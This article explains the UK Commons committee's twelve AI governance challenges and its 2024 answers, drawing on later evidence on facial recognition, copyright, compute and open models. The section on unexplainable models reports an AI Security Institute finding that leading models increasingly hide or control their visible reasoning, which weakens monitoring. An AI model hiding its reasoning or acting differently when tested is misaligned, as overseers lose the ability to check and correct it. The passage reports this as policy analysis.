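# The Twelve Challenges of AI Governance Set Out by the UK Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee

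## How the committee made its list

The twelve challenges of AI governance are problems that, in the view of a committee of British MPs, any system for governing artificial intelligence must address. They range from biased software to the possibility that AI threatens human life. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, then chaired by the Conservative MP Greg Clark, published the list on 31 August 2023 in an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*. In the same report, it urged ministers to introduce a short AI bill before the next general election. The committee returned to the list in its final report, *Governance of AI*, in May 2024 and suggested answers.

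### A committee that cannot make law

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines the spending, policies and administration of a government department. It has up to eleven members, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. They choose their own subjects, invite written submissions, question witnesses and publish their conclusions. Ministers cannot be members, the committee cannot introduce a bill, and the government does not have to follow its recommendations. The committee has a formal power to "send for persons, papers and records", but as the Institute for Government notes in *Select committees*, that power does not apply to ministers, and most people accept that committees have no real means of enforcing it against anyone else, so they rely on goodwill and the threat of embarrassment.

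A committee can count only on a reply from the government, which undertakes to answer each report within about two months but often takes longer (eleven weeks in this case). Chairs therefore try to get every member to agree to a report, since a unanimous one is harder for ministers to dismiss. In the summer of 2023 this committee had six Conservative members, four Labour and one from the Scottish National Party, and it was examining the policy of a Conservative government.

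### The inquiry

The committee opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022, under its earlier name, the Science and Technology Committee. Liz Truss resigned as Conservative leader a few hours later, as UKAuthority recorded in *Impact of AI on the public sector select committee inquiry launched*. The government had suggested a "pro-innovation framework" for AI regulation that July, according to Computer Weekly's *Parliamentary committee launches inquiry into AI governance*, and had promised firmer proposals by the end of the year. At the launch the committee stressed biased algorithms, poor transparency and how people might challenge automated decisions.

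The committee set a deadline of 25 November 2022 for written evidence (UK Parliament, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*). Five days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made the subject famous. The government's proposals, which the committee was examining, were delayed until 29 March 2023. Evidence submitted on time, such as the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Governance of artificial intelligence inquiry* (2022), dated 24 November, therefore predates both.

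The hearings fell on the other side of ChatGPT's release. Over six days the committee questioned 24 people:

| Date (2023) | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 25 January | Two Oxford machine-learning researchers; the trade body techUK; the medical AI firm Jiva.ai |
| 22 February | BT, Google and Microsoft; two computer science professors |
| 8 March | The drug discovery firm Exscientia; two professors who work on AI in medicine |
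| 29 March | A professor of education; an education software company; the International Baccalaureate; a London science teacher |
| 10 May | UK Music; the actors' union Equity; two intellectual property lawyers, one of them an academic |
| 24 May | The Metropolitan Police; the National Physical Laboratory; the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy; a legal academic from the Alan Turing Institute |

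The committee had also received and published more than 100 written submissions by then. On 19 July, eight of its eleven members, five Conservative and three Labour, met and agreed the whole draft, and the minutes record no vote.

### The policy under examination

The government had set out its proposals in a white paper (a formal statement of intended policy) called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. At its centre were five principles:

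- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Ministers wanted existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, to work out what the five principles meant in their own fields. A central team in government would help them by tracking risks and looking for gaps. Ministers planned to start without a new law, but expected to add one later, "when parliamentary time allows", that would place a due regard duty on regulators, legally obliging them to take the principles into account.

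Meanwhile, the European Union's legislators were negotiating an AI Act that would regulate uses of AI according to their risk, banning some and placing obligations on the suppliers and users of other systems.

The committee thought relying on existing regulators was a sensible way to start, because new bodies take time to set up, and it welcomed the white paper as "an initial effort". It did not prefer the European model, but it criticised the government's pace and questioned whether every regulator had the staff, money and legal powers for the job.

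Some of the support the committee reported for the government's approach is weaker than it looks. In its discussion of the white paper, the interim report quotes Jen Gennai of Google, who favoured "a principles-based approach", and Hugh Milward of Microsoft, who also liked the idea of principles. Both gave evidence on 22 February, five weeks before the white paper came out, so they can only have been endorsing the general idea. Of the six hearings, just the two in May took place after its publication.

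### How a challenge is built

The interim report has 124 numbered paragraphs, which the committee summarised at the end in 22 conclusions and recommendations, nine of them recommendations. The committee asked ChatGPT for a 100-word introduction to a select committee report on AI governance and printed the result as the opening paragraph. It disclosed this in the second paragraph, where it remarked that the technology was "not yet a perfect substitute for the way things are done now".

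The report has a chapter on the benefits of AI before it turns to the challenges. Witnesses described tools that help doctors diagnose patients, speed up the search for drugs and take over routine paperwork. They also described tools that tutor pupils or save teachers time, though the committee worried about the future of coursework.

Then comes the list. In brief, the twelve are:

1. **Bias:** AI can introduce or perpetuate unacceptable prejudice.
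2. **Privacy:** it can identify people and use their data in ways the public does not want.
3. **Misrepresentation:** it can fake what someone did or said.
4. **Access to data:** few organisations hold the very large datasets that the most powerful AI needs.
5. **Access to compute:** few can get the computing power.
6. **Black box:** some systems cannot explain their results.
7. **Open source:** open code may help transparency and innovation, while closed code may make harms easier to regulate.
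8. **Intellectual property and copyright:** some AI tools make use of other people's work.
9. **Liability:** someone may have to answer for harm that third parties do with AI.
10. **Employment:** AI will disrupt jobs.
11. **International coordination:** the technology is global and most law is national.
12. **Existential:** some people think AI is a major threat to human life.

The committee presents each challenge in the same way. It states the problem in a sentence, then summarises what witnesses, submissions and the press said about it, usually in three or four paragraphs. The section on access to compute is typical, though shorter than most. After the opening statement, the committee cites Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, who attributes part of the recent progress in AI to a huge growth in computing power and warns that university researchers may fall behind private firms.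 The committee then mentions the government's plans for a new supercomputer and for early access to the models of three AI companies, but does not say whether those plans were adequate or what else ministers should do.

Some witnesses proposed remedies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, wanted a law to give researchers access to data held by large technology companies. The committee reported this proposal without taking a view. It came closest to taking one on copyright, where it wrote in the opening statement that the rights of the people who made the content "must be enforced", but it did not explain how.

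The MPs did not rank the twelve either, and the amount they wrote about each one does not indicate its importance. Privacy and the existential challenge got six paragraphs each, while data and compute got two each. Five of the six paragraphs on privacy are about police use of facial recognition, most likely because the committee had spent a morning questioning the Metropolitan Police about it.

Paragraph 88 makes a single recommendation for the whole list, that the government's approach "should address each of the twelve challenges", at home and abroad. This is very easy to accept. In its November 2023 reply, the government agreed with all twelve and listed things it was already doing, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *Governance of AI Report*.

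Clark thought the list a clear advance on the white paper. He told reporters that the five principles were "at a higher level of abstraction", while the challenges were "more concrete and more specific", according to Computer Weekly's *MPs say UK at real risk of falling behind on AI regulation* (2023). He seems about half right. The challenges on bias, the black box and liability more or less restate fairness, transparency and accountability as problems, and a regulator would learn little more from one version than from the other. The main improvement is that the list also covers copyright, jobs, and who owns the data and the computers, none of which the five principles deal with. But it nearly drops contestability. None of the twelve challenges covers how a person can contest a decision a machine has made about them, although the committee had named that question when it launched the inquiry.

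### What the evidence can support

The committee's 24 witnesses were a respectable cross-section of people who use or study AI in Britain. Nine worked or studied at universities. Others came from large and small companies, the creative industries, the police and schools. But the committee listed no witnesses from OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies building the most powerful models, and neither company was behind any of the 103 written submissions it listed. Google and Microsoft gave both oral and written evidence, and DeepMind, by then part of Google, also sent in a paper.

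The committee had to rely on a technical report and a press interview with OpenAI's chief scientist to learn why the company kept its models closed, and it could not ask follow-up questions. This matters little for a challenge like bias in recruitment software, but a good deal for compute, unexplainable models and existential risk, where the companies knew things about their own systems that no outside professor could. Microsoft was an imperfect stand-in because it had just announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. The gap was avoidable, at least for model developers in general, since the developer Stability AI was at the first hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's own inquiry into large language models.

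The committee also published its list before questioning the heads of the main digital regulators, which is perhaps stranger, given that the government's whole scheme depended on regulators. It questioned them on 25 October 2023, eight weeks after publication, and the Secretary of State only in December. The Information Commissioner's Office and several health regulators had submitted written evidence before the list came out.

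A list compiled this way can show that informed people had raised each problem and that MPs of both main parties agreed the government should address it. It cannot show how likely or serious the problems are, because nobody measured them, or that there are only twelve. The committee chose to hear about health, education, the creative industries and policing, and different hearings might well have produced a different list. In July 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute instead examined who would actually supervise AI in each area of the economy. Computer Weekly reported that the institute found no regulator with clear overall responsibility in recruitment, much of education and policing, and parts of central government. Anyone can check a finding of that kind and refute it if it is wrong, but it is hard to see what would refute the statement that AI will disrupt jobs.

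The committee also left a tension in its thinking unresolved. It warned readers against seeing AI as "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions", and compared it to other tools that people instruct. Yet its twelfth challenge rests partly on the fear that AI could escape human control. The MPs reported both sides of the dispute over that risk and asked for protections in case the fear was justified.

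Published criticism of the method is sparse, perhaps because several early commentators had contributed to the inquiry. Hayleigh Bosher, a witness, summarised the report neutrally for The IPKat, an intellectual property blog, in *UK Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Report on AI* (2023). Technology's Legal Edge's *UK parliamentary committee sets the stage for the future of artificial intelligence* (2023) mentions that Coran Darling and Tim Clement-Jones had both given evidence. The law firm Reed Smith, in *AI a double edged sword*, granted that the challenges were already familiar but thought it significant that they were now recognised in an official report.

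The harshest criticism came from two reader comments under Bosher's post. One reader compared the report to "the results of a Google search", discussed "as if at a dinner party", and complained that it had no real discussion of surveillance, financial markets, the courts, weapons or the teaching of young children. The other called it "general to the point of hollowness" and pointed out that it did not address reform of data protection law. Neither Bosher nor the committee replied to either comment there.

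These blog comments overstate the case. The committee discussed police facial recognition at some length and touched on weapons and schools. But it said nothing about AI in the courts or about trading that might destabilise markets, and it mentioned the Data Protection Act only in passing, while reporting a campaign group's evidence. The charge of superficiality is harder to dismiss, since the committee gave compute only two paragraphs.

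A separate worry, raised by Labour frontbencher Alex Davies-Jones, was that "big players" would dictate the government's AI summit that November and have too much influence over its policy. In PoliticsHome's *Government Urged To "Get On With" Regulating AI*, Clark, whose committee had consulted Google and Microsoft, responded that he was "not terribly worried" about government bias towards the big firms. But he said they were likely to dominate the market, and ministers would have to decide whether they wanted a few large companies or many smaller ones. The interim report leaves that question open, but Clark promised a "steer" in the final one.

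## Six challenges about harm to people: bias, privacy, misrepresentation, copyright, liability and jobs

In May 2024, the committee published the guidance Clark had promised, in the last chapter of its final report. It called its twelve answers a "starter for ten", meaning an opening attempt. Six of the challenges concern harm that AI can do to particular people, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased program or a musician whose songs are used to train a model without payment.

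A later inquiry by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, offers a check on three of the answers. The committee spent more than a year examining whether British law protects people from harm by AI, held ten hearings and received over 70 written submissions. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, concluded that the law does not protect them. The inquiry concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy, which correspond closely to the challenges on bias, privacy and liability.

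### Bias

Most of what the committee heard about bias concerned data. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, told the MPs that models trained on prejudiced past decisions "will faithfully reproduce that bias". The committee's examples were recruitment tools that associate women's names with traditionally female jobs, and racial bias in insurance prices. Better data would not remove every bias. Manish Patel of the medical firm Jiva.ai said that some medical formulas are themselves biased, including the body mass index, which a statistician worked out in the 1830s from the heights and weights of men.

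In 2024 the committee proposed that organisations should have to submit AI to independent testing before using it. It also proposed that developers and users should have to summarise what they have done about bias in the training data and publish statistics on the bias that remains in the results, much as large employers publish their gender pay gaps.

The comparison with pay gaps is imperfect because the law sets out how employers must calculate a pay gap, whereas bias has several competing measures. A recruitment tool might reject men and women at the same rate and still make more mistakes about the women. The committee did not say which measure firms should report, and a firm free to choose would presumably pick a flattering one.

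In September 2026, British regulators still had no general power to test AI systems before release, according to the human rights committee's announcement of its findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee's witnesses described prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people.

### Privacy and police facial recognition

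In 2024 the committee said regulators should publish detailed guidance on how to balance privacy against the benefits of AI, and should punish or ban uses that get the balance wrong. It did not say where the balance lies in particular cases, such as police facial recognition.

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people filmed in the street with a watchlist. Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police told the committee in May 2023 that the force had used the technology six times that year, including at the King's coronation. It had produced four true alerts and no false ones, and officers had made two arrests.

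The software calculates a score for how similar two faces are, which does not establish that they belong to the same person. The police choose a threshold, the score at which the system raises an alert. With a lower threshold, the system catches more of the people on the watchlist but also flags more passers-by who are not on it. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) measured this trade-off for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In the summer of 2022, volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times. The study compared the footage with 178,000 other people's faces, in equal numbers from each demographic group, to see how often the software made a false match.

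| Threshold | Watchlist members recognised | False alert rate, 178,000 faces | Estimated rate, 10,000 faces | Volunteers falsely matched | Of whom Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | under 0.004% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 6 | 4 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 15 | 11 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 33 | 22 |

At its default threshold of 0.60, and with some adjustments to how it detects faces, the software recognised 89% of watchlist members. Mansfield estimated that at this setting it would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 6,000 if the watchlist held 10,000 faces. At 0.56, false alerts were more than four times as common, and two thirds of the people wrongly matched were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. That imbalance is too large to be explained by chance, but Mansfield found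 no statistically significant imbalance at 0.60 or above, and recommended that the police use thresholds in that range where possible.

The Met took this as evidence that its system was unbiased at those settings. Professor Fussey, whose criticism appears in Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, objected that the force was relying on just seven false matches. He is right that this is too few to show that the software is fair, though it may also be too few to show that it is unfair. None of the seven people was White, although White volunteers made 45% of the walks.

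The four true alerts that Chiswick reported are even weaker evidence. If half of all alerts were false, there would still be a one in sixteen chance of four true ones in a row. There were no false alerts to compare between ethnic groups, and the figures leave out anyone on the watchlist whom the system missed. Mansfield expected one or two false alerts a day with crowds like those in his study, so six days without any may be partly due to smaller crowds, shorter watchlists or a higher threshold.

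Mansfield told the committee he believed the Met had not been using the settings at which bias appeared. The campaign group Big Brother Watch said it had seen documents showing that the force often set the threshold below 0.6, and as low as 0.55 in 2017 and 2018. Both may be right, since Mansfield was describing recent practice and the group was describing older deployments. The older software was also less accurate, with about one false alert per 1,000 people. But the group noted that the Met's policy appeared to let the threshold vary, which would leave only the force's own judgement to keep it at a safe level. The committee reported the dispute but did not propose a minimum threshold, then or in its 2024 answers.

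The Met has since gone far beyond six deployments, scanning more than three million people in a year, and 80% of those it wrongly flagged were Black, according to Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* (2025). That percentage is probably based on a handful of people. In a British Transport Police pilot, cameras scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). At that rate, scanning three million faces would produce about nine false alerts.

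A bigger problem emerged in searches of the Police National Database, where detectives use facial recognition to look for the face in a still image. In Mansfield's 2023 tests of that kind of search, the right person was always the top match, but he had tested the Met's software from the company NEC, and the national database used a different algorithm. When the laboratory tested that algorithm, it found that at certain settings false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had warned the committee about this in 2023, calling the earlier tests "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*.

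Police chiefs had known about the bias in the national database, and had ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it. But Liberty Investigates found that the share of searches producing a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, and that the chiefs reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were losing leads. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, did not learn of the bias until late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The delay is a problem for the committee's 2024 answer, which depended on regulators to punish the misuse of AI, because regulators cannot act on misuse they don't know about.

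The Home Office responded in *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* that the police were confident their training and procedures protected the public from the bias, and said it had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. It had also bought a new algorithm. In a March letter to the Home Secretary, *Facial recognition technology* (2026), the human rights committee inferred that forces outside a pilot were still using the old algorithm, and asked whether any rule required the police to use only settings without significant bias. The policing minister had described the law as "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand". The government was consulting on replacing it, without a clear timetable, while planning to send out 40 more vans with live facial recognition. In September the same committee found the right to privacy "under serious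 threat".

### Misrepresentation

The third challenge is about deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, video or sound made with AI. Paul Fleming, who leads the actors' union Equity, told the committee that software could turn still pictures of a politician into a video of a speech that never happened. The MPs also worried about fraud, because many banks use a customer's voice to confirm who is calling, and AI can already copy a voice.

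The committee's 2023 evidence on elections was weaker. It cited Steve Rolf, a researcher at the University of Sussex, on the danger that fakes pose to democracy, but his example, social media algorithms that might discourage wavering voters from turning out, did not depend on fakes. By 2024 the committee had better examples. One was a deepfake video of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, promoting an investment scheme. Another was an audio clip in which Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, seemed to call for Remembrance weekend to be postponed. Both spread widely, though the committee had no evidence that either changed anyone's vote.

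For the coming election, the committee wanted regulators to fine platforms that were slow to remove such material and to hold their senior managers personally liable. It also proposed a public awareness campaign.

The final report added sexual deepfakes, which the committee had not mentioned under this challenge in 2023. The government had just amended its Criminal Justice Bill to make it a crime to create a sexually explicit deepfake of someone without their consent. The committee welcomed this and asked the next government to introduce a similar law if the bill ran out of time, which it did when Parliament closed for the 2024 election. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then made it an offence to create such an image of an adult. Of the committee's answers on these six challenges, this is the one Parliament most clearly turned into law, although the government had proposed it first. In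 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights still listed sexualised deepfakes of women and girls among the harms it had heard about.

### Copyright

Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, the chief executive of UK Music, told the committee that anyone who uses another person's work needs permission, but that people were feeding songs into AI systems and could make money from the results without that permission. He had no evidence of any company asking for a licence to train AI on his members' work.

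Text and data mining means using software to copy and analyse large amounts of material in search of patterns. Since 2014, British copyright law has allowed this without permission for non-commercial research. In 2022 ministers proposed extending the exception to any purpose, including commercial AI training, but they withdrew the plan in February 2023 after protests from the creative industries. A group representing libraries and archives told the committee that the withdrawal would deprive the country of much of the benefit of AI.

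Ministers turned to a voluntary code of practice instead. The Intellectual Property Office brought together technology firms, creative businesses and researchers to write it, and hoped to have a draft by the end of July 2023. By February 2024 the government had admitted that the group could not agree. The committee pointed out that developers could benefit from free use of copyrighted work while the talks stalled, so they had little reason to hurry.

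The Committee's 2024 answer on copyright was unusually specific. It thought a solution would inevitably require developers to pay for past infringements and license works for future use, and would probably need a new authority to run the scheme. If developers and rights holders would not agree to this, the Committee said, the government should impose it.

The committee assumed that developers had broken the law, which no British court had decided. The first major case, Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, did not settle the matter. The High Court rejected most of the claim in November 2025, but Getty had already dropped its complaint about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. A British licensing scheme might well face the same difficulty, unless it applied to any model on sale in Britain, wherever it was trained.

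In December 2024 the new Labour government proposed to let developers train AI on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. The proposal was close to the exception its predecessor had withdrawn, and it provoked similar protests. By March 2026 ministers no longer preferred that option but had not adopted the committee's licensing plan in its place.

### Liability

The Trades Union Congress told the committee that complex AI supply chains make it hard to identify who is responsible for discrimination. For example, an employer might buy a recruitment tool that one company built on another company's general AI model. If the tool unfairly rejects disabled applicants, the employer did not design it, the toolmaker can blame the model, and the model's developer may never have heard of the employer. Real supply chains are often longer, with cloud services and outside data suppliers in several countries.

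The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that developers, the firms that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them should all have obligations. DeepMind, which had an interest in the question because it develops models, agreed that responsibility should be spread along the chain, but wanted to divide it according to which part was most likely to lead to harm and how far each firm could comply in practice. The model developer in the example would have duties from the start under the institute's approach, but under DeepMind's it could argue that only the toolmaker and the employer were in a position to prevent the discrimination.

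The committee did not choose between them. In 2024 it said that nobody who uses AI to do harm should escape the consequences, and asked the government and regulators to publish guidance on who is liable under existing law. It also said they should, where appropriate, settle the question in legislation rather than leave it to the courts.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights did take a side, finding that large developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less money and are less able to spot the risks. It said responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent harm. This is very close to DeepMind's test, but the human rights committee used it to argue for stronger duties on developers. It recommended requiring every firm in the chain to check high-risk systems for dangers to human rights, with duties that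 depend on the firm's role and the seriousness of the risk. It suggested the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for the details, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*.

Liability rules are also of little use to people who do not know that AI was involved. The human rights committee found that people often do not know, and that they lack effective ways to challenge decisions made with the help of AI. Two months later, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed inadequate liability and redress among ten critical gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements.

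### Jobs

Sir Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, told the committee in May 2023 that the effect of AI on jobs "could be as big as the industrial revolution was". Osborne expected routine tasks and low-level decisions to go very quickly. Hugh Milward of Microsoft was more relaxed. Three weeks before the company announced Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, he told the committee that AI was "a co-pilot, not an autopilot" and would help people rather than replace them.

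These views can be reconciled. If an AI assistant lets four clerks do the work of five, it has not replaced any of them, but one may still lose their job. Vallance thought AI might leave many people without work, or with jobs that only humans can do.

In 2024 the committee mainly recommended education, beginning in schools and continuing through training schemes for adults. It also asked for a government review of AI's effects on skills and employment, similar to the 2017 Taylor review of working practices, and for a plan to retrain people whose jobs were at risk. These measures suit Milward's forecast better than Vallance's more pessimistic one, because training helps people whose work is changing but does much less for them if there are fewer jobs overall.

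British estimates from 2026 do not show which forecast was closer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suggesting that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. The top of that range could be worth £38 billion a year in extra output. But these figures forecast how much workers will produce, which could rise with either more jobs or fewer.

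The human rights committee heard about AI systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. In the employment section of its 2023 report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked which jobs would survive and how people might retrain, but not how employers would use AI to manage their staff.

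## Six challenges about control of the technology: data, compute, unexplainable models, open source, international rules and existential risk

The other six challenges are more about who can build, inspect and, if necessary, stop AI than about what it does to individual people.

### Data

A language model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers to get better at predicting its training material. Larger models trained on more material generally do better, but they cost more to train, and a developer pays most of that cost before selling anything. A company with hundreds of millions of users can spread the cost among them and collect data from them. The Ada Lovelace Institute told the committee that large stores of data explained why certain developers were ahead.

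AI developers need good data as well as large amounts of it. Andrew Hopkins, chief executive of the drug discovery firm Exscientia, said that 40% of its staff were laboratory biologists, who ran experiments to produce data good enough for its algorithms. A start-up without laboratories or millions of users has no obvious way to catch up with companies that have them.

The institute wanted a law to open large firms' data to researchers, while Creative Commons, a non-profit that promotes open licences, wanted new, open datasets to be created. The committee's 2024 answer was closer to Creative Commons' position. It proposed a National Data Bank that would give start-ups anonymised data from the NHS, the BBC and government, but it did not propose opening up large firms' own data. The idea for the bank came from a paper by Air Street Capital, which invests in AI start-ups.

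It relied on the Competition and Markets Authority to restrain those firms. The authority could fine them for abusing their market power or demand changes to mergers. It was then looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, but decided in March 2025 that the partnership fell outside its merger powers.

A data bank might well help a small firm build a tool for reading hospital scans, but it would do little for a firm trying to compete with Google on general-purpose models, since Google could presumably use the same public data. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised something similar, a National Data Library. The projects announced in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026) test how public bodies can join up their data, but as the title suggests, they are mainly meant to improve public services.

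In its answer on data, the committee also said that trained people should always review algorithmic decisions in areas such as insurance and recruitment, and that anyone affected should have a right to challenge them. The 2023 list did not include this right to challenge decisions, and few readers would look for it under access to data.

### Compute

The need for computing power, like the need for data, favours large firms because the largest costs come upfront. In 2024 the committee welcomed the government's plan for an AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, but complained that ministers had not explained how researchers and start-ups would gain access. It asked for an action plan with terms of access, and for a study of whether to set up a National Compute Cluster.

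The government has since built the first stage of the resource, which is backed by £250 million and consists of two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*). Isambard-AI alone cost £225 million and started up in July 2025 (Olson, 2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*). The consultancy London Economics, which evaluated the resource for the government, found that 43 British universities had used it for 414 projects. About two fifths of users said it had led to new innovations, products or services, although users who want more computing time have a reason to praise it.

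Other countries are building faster. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world rankings in the year to November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. The government plans to expand the resource to twenty times its 2025 size by 2030. But a second consultancy, Technopolis, expects British demand for AI compute to grow about thirtyfold by 2031, from 33–40 billion chip-hours a year to 1.1 trillion. If both figures are right, public capacity will fall as a share of demand.

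Technopolis's figures, including its estimate that national facilities already meet about 15% of demand, should be treated with some caution. Using 33 billion chip-hours in a year would take nearly four million chips running day and night, and Isambard-AI has about 5,400. The 15% probably reflects use among the people Technopolis surveyed, and it acknowledged that the survey was likely to over-represent users of national machines.

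Another national supercomputer is due in Edinburgh. Labour and the Conservatives argued at length over whether the previous government had set aside money for it. EPCC (2026), the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, reported in its autumn 2026 newsletter that it was still buying the machine and expected to begin the service in early 2028.

Sir Nigel Shadbolt had warned the committee that universities might be left behind. The policy has helped them, and national facilities now supply just under a third of the compute that academics use. The policy has not put Britain in competition with the largest developers. Computer Weekly's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (2026) presented the government's £60 million grant to laboratories at Oxford and University College London as recognition that the country could not match big technology firms on cash and compute.

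### Unexplainable models

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions that other programmers can read. A neural network instead depends on billions of numbers that training sets automatically. An engineer can look at every one of them and still not know why the system turned down a loan application. The law firm Burges Salmon told the committee that better-performing systems tend to be harder to explain.

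Shadbolt called it "a counsel of despair" to suppose that future AI must be this opaque, and said society should demand systems that show more of how they reach their results. Hopkins said Exscientia already did this by tracing each prediction back to the data behind it. A group of clinicians and researchers in Birmingham thought explanation was desirable but should not be compulsory. They pointed out that other parts of medicine are also fairly opaque, and that doctors can reasonably use a treatment that has proved safe and effective.

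The clinicians are right about much of medicine. If a trial shows that a program finds more tumours than radiologists do, most patients would rather have the program than an explanation. But such a trial needs a stable product with a narrow task and a measurable result, and a general chatbot has thousands of tasks. Someone whose job application a program has rejected also needs to know the reason to contest the decision, however well the program performs on average.

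In 2024 the committee mostly agreed with the clinicians. It told regulators to accept that models could not be fully explained and to focus on testing their outputs, while still trying to find out how models produce them. It cited an expert paper, written for an AI summit in Seoul, which concluded that researchers could not yet explain clearly how general-purpose models reach their outputs.

The committee also warned that a human supervisor "may be unequal to the power and complexity" of a model. This warning is in tension with its demand, in the answer on data, for trained people to review algorithmic decisions, because a reviewer who cannot follow the model may just approve its answers.

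Developers have since trained models to write out their reasoning before they answer. This seemed to partly show how they reach a conclusion, but the written reasoning is becoming less informative. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

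This makes Shadbolt's demand harder to meet, at least where the explanation has to come from the model itself. It also creates a problem for the committee's alternative of testing outputs, which works only if a model behaves in use as it did under test. Reading the model's reasoning was one way to check that.

Ministers have tried to encourage a market in independent checking of AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out their plans, and Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that they then set up a consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing. More checkers would be useful, but no general rule requires developers to hire them.

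### Open source

In 2023 the committee treated open source mainly as a question about code. The weights, the numbers that training produces, matter more for modern models. Anyone who downloads the weights and has suitable hardware can run and alter the model without paying to train it again. Open release is therefore one way around the shortage of data and compute. Creative Commons told the committee that the ability to develop AI should not belong to "a narrow few". Mihaela van der Schaar, a Cambridge professor who works on AI in medicine, wanted health authorities to encourage open platforms so that others could inspect and test them.

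OpenAI said it kept the details of its GPT-4 model secret for reasons of competition and safety. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said it would one day be quite easy to do great harm with such models. The two reasons are hard to separate, because secrecy keeps a model from both criminals and rivals. The committee was aware of this overlap, and remarked elsewhere in its interim report that established firms sometimes call for regulation to protect their position.

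By 2024 Meta was offering the weights of its Llama models for download, but it barred other developers from using Llama to train their own models. Any app with more than 700 million monthly users also needed a licence, which Meta could refuse. The committee now said the question was whether the market was diverse enough to offer both open and closed models, and it took investment in both as evidence that it was. Yet in its answer on data it had said that a small group of leading developers was reaping the benefits of advanced AI, arguably at the expense of competition.

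The effect of open models on competition is also the wrong test of their safety. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images online, told the committee that people were making such images with AI, mostly using open-source tools. It wanted regulators to have more oversight of open models before their release. Oversight at that stage matters because developers cannot recall downloaded weights or make anyone install a correction, and users can remove the safeguards. The committee responded by asking how the government would fund police and regulators to deal with the harmful material, which means acting after release.

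Michelle Donelan, then the Secretary of State, had given the MPs a better test, which was that the level of concern about an open model should depend on what it can do. Under this test, a government could leave most models alone and concentrate on the few whose release would be dangerous, although it would have to decide which those were.

Nobody can recall an open model, which is sometimes an advantage. In June 2026, as Olson recounts, the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models. It could not have blocked access to weights already stored on a British server. The same month, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced funding to give open-source developers access to computers, according to Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (2026).

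### International rules

Michael Osborne told the committee that countries should agree common principles for AI because they face very similar problems. It also heard that the United States and the European Union, with its AI Act, would probably set the world's standards in practice. The committee wanted Britain to invite as many countries as possible to the summit planned for late 2023, and to set up a separate forum of liberal democracies that would protect one another against hostile states and groups using AI. Having both makes some sense, because rival countries can usefully discuss how to prevent accidents but are unlikely to share their defences.

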